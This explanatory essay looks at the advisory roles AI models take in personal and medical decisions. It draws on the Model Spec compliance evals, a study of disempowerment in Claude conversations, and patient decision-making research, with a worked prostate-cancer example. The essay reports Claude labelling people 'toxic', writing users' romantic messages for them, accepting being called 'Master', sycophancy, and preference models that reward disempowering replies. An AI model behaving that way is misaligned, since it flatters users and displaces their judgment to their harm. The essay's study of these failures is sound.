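The same approved reply shows why someone might accuse these documents of favoring one culture's idea of autonomy. It assumes that one person makes the decision and should look inward for the answer. In a family that makes such decisions together, the natural question might be what her parents think. The patient Agarwal and Murinson describe, who decides with her relatives, would get better help from an advisor that asked how her family makes decisions.

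OpenAI's models are supposed to adapt to the user. The 2025 rules on objectivity include varying cultural perspectives, and the new version adds guidance on social norms and on using what GPT knows about the user. In the section with the break-up example, OpenAI also tells the model to support people's ties to others. But a default affects everyone who doesn't mention their background, and few people would think to explain how their family makes decisions before asking about a boyfriend. The shift toward personal ambition in Rahman and colleagues' experiment is another reason to check what the default does.

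A defender of the default could argue that somebody has to have the final word, and that giving it to users protects people whose families would force a decision on them. That is a good reason to let users decide, but the AI can do so without assuming that they should think the decision through alone.

### Do the models follow their instructions?

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI has published a general test of how well its models comply with the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each testing one of 225 points in the Model Spec. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

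| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better than GPT-4o, but Guo and Wolfe say some improvement is to be expected because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. They caution against relying too much on the absolute scores because the test doesn't weight the rules by importance or by how often they come up. Since the test, OpenAI has released newer models and rewritten the Model Spec.

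The overall score is little help in judging how a model handles personal dilemmas. There are fewer than three conversations for each point, so a model could fail every question like "Should I break up with him?" and still score close to 90%. The test conversations are also short and simple, while someone deciding whether to end a relationship may talk to a chatbot for hours and push back whenever it doesn't answer.

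Assistants can follow some instructions much more closely than others. The GPT-4o agent in the career trial was told to keep its replies short and to challenge people. It mostly kept its replies short but almost never challenged anyone. The sycophancy that Cheng's team measured also goes against OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents.

### When people hand over the judgment

Real conversations are better evidence of what assistants do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyze 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site, and the researchers did not read users' messages themselves. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

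They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values or what she did next, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential for these harms:

- **Reality distortion** is when the conversation could give the user false beliefs. For example, Claude might agree with Ruth that her partner is manipulating her, on the strength of one text message.
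- **Value judgment distortion** is when the user hands moral or other value judgments to Claude. Ruth might ask whether a good partner would turn the job down, and simply adopt the answer.
- **Action distortion** is when the user hands over a value-laden decision or action. Ruth might have Claude write the message that ends the relationship, then send it unchanged.

Severe reality distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and severe value judgment distortion and action distortion were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for harm rather than a harm in itself.

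These rates understate the risk for people with personal dilemmas, because they include conversations about code and spreadsheets. Disempowerment potential was concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. In a later count by Anthropic, 6% of conversations were requests for personal guidance. If every severe case of reality distortion came from that 6%, the rate among those conversations could be nearly 1 in 60. The true rate is probably well below that, since people can develop false beliefs without asking for advice, but it could be much higher than the overall rate.

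In some of the conversations, Claude's behavior was very different from what Anthropic says it wants. Claude called people it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship, without helping them clarify their own values. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

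There was also some evidence of actual harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In these cases, Claude had gone beyond recommending and taken over part of the user's relationship, although at the user's request.

### What users thought of it

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds. These conversations also became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't know the cause. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

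The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, then reward the assistant for replies that score well. The researchers found that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. Part of a developer's training process could therefore work against a document it had carefully written about autonomy.

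It is less clear that the users were wrong to be pleased. They rated the conversations before they could know how the advice would turn out, and the researchers accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The researchers also say that deferring isn't always a mistake. Someone who has thought for weeks and then asks for a verdict might have good reasons to hand over a value judgment, much like a patient who wants the doctor to choose.

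The study's definition of disempowerment also limits what the study can show about the four roles. The researchers hold that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", an idea they link to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. On that view, an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, even if it means well. The Emanuels' deliberative doctor, who argues that some values are more worth holding, would almost by definition seem to risk disempowering the patient, even if the patient thought the argument over and agreed. The study gives good reason to worry about an AI that supplies verdicts and scripts on demand, but it doesn't compare such an AI with one that argues openly and then asks the user what she thinks.

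## Which role fits which choice?

Emanuel and Emanuel wanted doctors to be deliberative as a rule but accepted that each of the other roles is sometimes right. In an emergency, when stopping to ask for consent could cause irreversible harm, the doctor may act paternalistically. At a walk-in clinic, a doctor who will see a patient only once has little chance to learn her values and may just inform her. The interpretive role suits a patient whose values are clear but conflict. Their example is a 65-year-old woman, previously treated for leukemia, who has decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returns. It returns a few months before her first grandchild is due, and she is torn between refusing treatment and trying to live long enough to see the baby.

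The patient already believes that grandchildren matter and that chemotherapy is miserable, so her doctor would help more by asking why she decided against chemotherapy than by persuading her of either. If she thought a few more months would be pointless, the baby may have changed her mind. But if she dreaded dying in a hospital, she still has that fear, and she may end up in one before the birth.

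These exceptions depend on how much time there is, how settled the patient's values are and how well the doctor knows her. Emanuel and Emanuel don't discuss what a doctor should do when the patient asks for a particular role.

### What patients say they want

Researchers usually measure patients' preferred role in decisions with the Control Preferences Scale, which goes back to work by Lesley Degner and Jeff Sloan in the early 1990s. Patients see five cartoon cards, each describing a different way to divide the decision, and say which they prefer. *Do socio-economically disadvantaged patients prefer shared decision-making?* gives the wording of the cards, which the table shortens. The figures come from *Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer* (Singh, 2010), which pools six North American studies with 3,491 patients.

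| Who makes the final decision | Patients who wanted this | Patients who got this |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| The patient, after seriously considering the doctor's opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Both together | 49.1% | 34.3% |
| The doctor, after seriously considering the patient's opinion | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| The doctor | 9.4% | 21.7% |

Researchers often merge the first two rows and the last two, which gives 26% who want to decide, 49% who want to share the decision and 25% who want to delegate it. Merging them obscures how few people want either extreme, since about 86% chose one of the three middle cards, on which both opinions count.

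The share of patients who want to delegate decisions varies a lot between groups, so an advisor who guesses from averages will often be wrong. In Singh's data, 49% of patients who had only been to grade school wanted to delegate, compared with 22% of those who had studied beyond high school. The share was 40.5% among 200 people with advanced cancer in *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, but 8% among the 71 kidney transplant patients in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*.

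The scale has two limits. Most studies replace the original card-sorting with a single question, and the *In-Depth Review of the History and Use of the Control Preference Scale* reports that little is known about how well that version works. The scale also measures who people want to make the decision, while the four roles differ mainly in whose values count. A woman who picks "the doctor" may want a paternalistic doctor, or one who finds out what she cares about and then decides for her.

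### Does it help to give people the role they want?

About 61% of the patients in Singh's study got the role they wanted. Of the rest, 57% had less say than they wanted and 43% had more, so doctors misjudge patients' preferences in both directions.

The evidence on whether a better match leads to better decisions is mixed. The ASCO Post's *Physician controlled decisions in cancer care linked to lower quality rating* describes a survey of 5,315 people with lung or colorectal cancer, who tended to rate their care lower when the doctor had controlled the decision. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* reports the researchers' conclusion that sharing helps even patients who want a smaller part. But the same article quotes a commentary by Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi, who point out that the questions about communication covered things that are mostly missing when a doctor decides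 alone. Shared decisions would therefore score better on those questions almost by definition.

*Shared decision-making and the lessons learned about decision regret in cancer patients* cites research in which patients who felt they had too much responsibility knew less about their treatment and regretted it more. *Decisional Conflict About Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy in Patients with Breast Cancer* studied women with a high-risk gene variant who were deciding whether to have a healthy breast removed. Those who preferred a passive role had more decisional conflict. Some may have wanted to hand over the decision because they found it so hard. If so, deciding for them would hide the difficulty without resolving it.

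Satisfaction is also a poor guide to which role fits a choice. Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020), in *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, surveyed 13,902 hospital patients and found that those who preferred to delegate were more satisfied with their care. Differences between satisfied and dissatisfied patients may therefore partly reflect how trusting the patients are.

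So an advisor should ask which role a person wants, but treat the answer only as a starting point. Doctors who don't ask may take control of decisions that depend on the patient's preferences. *Cancer patients' roles in treatment decisions* covers 10,939 decisions, of which doctors controlled 17.5%. Doctors tended to have more control when the cancer had spread, although the researchers considered palliative treatment for such cancers especially likely to depend on the patient's preferences. Perhaps very ill patients wanted to decide less, but someone could still ask about their values.

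### Changing roles within one conversation

An advisor can change roles as a conversation proceeds. In *Shared Decision Making*, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) divide a consultation into three steps. In "choice talk", the doctor makes sure the patient knows she has a choice. In "option talk", the two of them compare the options in more detail, often with a decision aid. In "decision talk", the doctor helps her work out what she prefers and decide. She may have formed her initial preferences without knowing many of the options, but by the end her preferences should be informed.

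In *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) revised the steps after consulting specialists, an online community and 316 practicing doctors. Choice talk became "team talk", in which the doctor also offers support and asks about the patient's goals. They changed it partly because patients who hear they have a choice may fear that the doctor is leaving them to make it alone. The suggested script for decision talk is "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision". The doctor can also go back a step, for example if hearing about a side effect in option talk makes the patient think of a new goal.

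In the Emanuels' terms, the doctor starts as an interpretive advisor, becomes an informative one to explain the options, and then returns to the interpretive role, perhaps with a recommendation. The procedure never has the doctor argue that the patient should care about something else. It is a sensible default for most value-laden choices because it establishes both the facts and the values before anyone makes a recommendation.

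In the consultation, 59% of the doctors agreed that the model could be helpful in practice, but this doesn't show that it improves decisions. Doctors may also spend most of their time on one step. In *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?*, observers classified what people said when cancer patients joined their doctors' case discussions. Option talk made up 78%, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. A chatbot that replies to every dilemma with a long list of options also spends too much of the conversation on that one step.

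### One cancer, four replies

Suppose Ruth's father, who is 62 and coaches a swimming team, has just learned that he has prostate cancer that hasn't spread. He asks an AI what to do.

The best evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Men on monitoring had regular blood tests and could have treatment later. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report the men's outcomes after about 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the side effects.

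| Outcome, per 100 men | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Cancer spread | 9.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Wore pads every day for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11 | 18–24 | 3–8 |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Leaked stool weekly, year 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The differences in deaths could easily be chance. The figures also compare the men by the plan they started with, though 61% of the monitoring group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns that the trial began before doctors used MRI scans to assess these cancers, and that over a third of the men had intermediate- or high-risk disease. The trial's figures therefore don't apply directly to a man today with a confirmed low-risk cancer, but they are good enough for an example.

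Here is how the AI might reply in each role if he has mentioned the swimming team and said he would hate to leak at the pool.

| Role | Reply |
|---|---|
| Paternalistic | "You need surgery. It halves the risk that the cancer will spread, so ask for the earliest date they have." |
| Informative | "About 3 in 100 men die of the cancer within 15 years, whichever option they start with. It spreads in about 9 in 100 who start with monitoring and 5 in 100 who are assigned to surgery. About 10 and 21 in 100 later need pads every day. Shall I go through radiotherapy and the effects on sex?" |
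| Interpretive | "You've said that regular tests wouldn't worry you much, but that leaking at the pool would make you give up coaching. That sounds to me like monitoring. Have I got that right?" |
| Deliberative | "I think you're letting embarrassment count for too much. Lowering the risk of a cancer that spreads matters more, for you and for the family who would look after you. I'd recommend surgery, but it's your decision." |

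The numbers in the paternalistic reply are correct, but it leaves out incontinence and describes the risk as falling by half, which sounds like a larger drop than 5 men in 100.

### How much worse is spread than incontinence?

To recommend surgery over monitoring, the AI has to assume something about how bad each outcome is. Count daily leaking as 1 unit of harm and the spread of the cancer as *s* units, and take the middle of each range for pads, which is 10 men in 100 with monitoring and 21 with surgery. The total harm per 100 men is then:

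- Monitoring: 9.4*s* + 10
- Surgery: 4.7*s* + 21

Monitoring and surgery do equal harm when 4.7*s* = 11, so *s* is about 2.3. If Ruth's father thinks spread is twice as bad as leaking (*s* = 2), monitoring does less harm, with 28.8 units against 30.4 for surgery. If he thinks it is five times as bad (*s* = 5), surgery does less harm, with 44.5 units against 57 for monitoring. Because of the ranges for pads, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.2.

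Surgery looks like an easy recommendation if leaking is the only harm counted, because many men would say at once that spread is more than 2.3 times as bad. At seven years, though, 12 fewer men in 100 had firm erections after surgery than with monitoring. If a man minds this loss as much as leaking, the break-even point rises to (11 + 12) ÷ 4.7, or about 4.9. The difference had largely disappeared by year 12, so he also has to decide how much the earlier years count.

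"Spread" is also less definite than it sounds. Of the 22 men in the monitoring group whose cancer had spread by ten years, only 3 had died of it by 15 years. Leaking can start straight after the operation, whereas spread may come a decade later or never. Donovan and colleagues chose not to set a threshold for how much leaking matters, because how much it bothers a man depends on things like his age, job and social life.

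Adding radiotherapy to the comparison makes the choice of outcomes look even more important. Men who had radiotherapy had less spread and less leaking than men who were monitored, so on these two outcomes it is better than monitoring whatever a man's values. It is also better than surgery unless he thinks spread is more than 50 times as bad as leaking. The choice depends on his values again only once the AI adds the bowel problems and the effects of the hormone treatment given with the radiation. So an advisor who decides which outcomes to include has already done much of the weighing.

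The AI can still recommend an option. It can say, "Between monitoring and surgery, I'd lean toward surgery if you think spread would be at least three times as bad as leaking and you don't much mind the effect on sex." The patient can then see which judgments are his to make, and he can reject the advice without disputing the statistics.

### Urgency and reversibility

An emergency justifies paternalism when waiting would do lasting harm and nearly everyone would want the same thing. If someone types that her husband has collapsed, an AI should tell her to call an ambulance before asking about her values. A deadline alone does not justify it. If Ruth's employer wants an answer by Friday, she has less time to talk, but the AI has no better idea of how much her partner's happiness should count.

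The hard cases are emergencies in which different people would want different things. Suppose a woman with a terminal lung disease tells an AI that she has chosen to die at home, and later in the conversation writes that she can't catch her breath. An ambulance might take her to intensive care, which she wanted to avoid, but she may have changed her mind now that she is frightened. The AI should tell her to ring her hospice's emergency line immediately, and to call an ambulance if nobody answers or she now wants one. If she had never mentioned a plan, it should tell her to call the ambulance, because she can leave the hospital later if she wants to, while a death from waiting would be irreversible.

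When a choice is irreversible, an advisor has more reason to slow down and check what the person values than to steer her harder. The option the advisor favors may be just as irreversible, as when a surgeon recommends an operation. A quick recommendation does little harm when the choice is easy to undo, since she can try it and see.

Monitoring is a mostly reversible choice for Ruth's father because he can still have surgery next year, though in a few men the cancer will spread in the meantime. Waiting can be even less reversible in other decisions. A woman of 39 who can't decide whether to have a child may hear "there's no rush" as neutral advice, but another three years of thinking could leave her unable to conceive.

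### Capacity and harm to others

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand a choice, weigh it and express a decision. When a patient lacks it, someone else has to decide, but her values still matter. Her family and doctors can interpret those values by asking what she would have wanted, though she can't take part.

Text gives an AI little basis for judging whether someone has the capacity to make a decision. A man might write that he has hardly slept for three days, has never felt better, and wants help resigning tonight so that he can put his savings into a business. He may be having a manic episode, or he may be excited about a good idea. If the AI treats him as competent and writes his resignation letter, he could lose his job and his savings while ill. If it decides that he is ill because the plan sounds reckless, it is treating its dislike of his choice as evidence that he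 lacks capacity.

His sleeplessness is a better reason for concern than his plan. The AI could tell him that three days of high energy without sleep can be a sign of mania, and urge him to see a doctor and talk to someone he trusts before he sends anything or moves any money. A two-day delay would do him little harm if he is well. This is mild soft paternalism, and it is easier to defend than refusing to discuss the business at all.

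An advisor has the best reason to be deliberative when a choice could harm others, as in the Emanuels' example of safer sex, because the user's values are then no longer the only ones that matter. But nearly every important choice hurts somebody. Ruth's partner will suffer if she goes, and her career may suffer if she stays for him. If any harm to another person allowed an AI to argue for its own values, it would do so almost constantly. In Ruth's case, the AI only needs to make sure that she has considered her partner.

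A harder case involves a man who learns that he carries a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of cancer. His sister has a 50% chance of carrying it too, and early screening could save her life. They haven't spoken for years, and he asks an AI to help him write to the rest of the family without letting her find out. He is entitled to keep his medical history private, and the AI may not know why they fell out, but his sister could die if nobody warns her. The AI should tell him that it thinks she ought to know, and offer to help him find a way to inform her without talking to her, such as a letter from his clinic. It shouldn't contact her itself or pretend that the law forces him to tell her.

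### Requests, clear values and knowing the person

When someone asks directly for an opinion, the advisor still needs to know what that person values. If Ruth's father writes only "Surgery or monitoring? Just tell me", the AI could first ask how he would feel about living with an untreated cancer. If he won't answer, it can give a recommendation and state the assumption behind it.

Someone who has thought for months, knows what he values and wants one missing figure needs only the informative role, and an AI that insists on exploring his feelings will waste his time. But someone who says firmly that he wants the cancer "out" may not know that men who start with monitoring die of it about as rarely as men who have surgery. The AI should give him the facts first, then ask whether he still feels the same.

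By the Emanuels' reasoning about the walk-in clinic, an AI that has just met someone should begin by informing, then move to the interpretive role as it learns more. An AI that has read only four sentences about Ruth's father would be presumptuous to tell him that he is too easily embarrassed. His wife could say it with much more justification, and she might know that he is afraid of losing the team rather than embarrassed.
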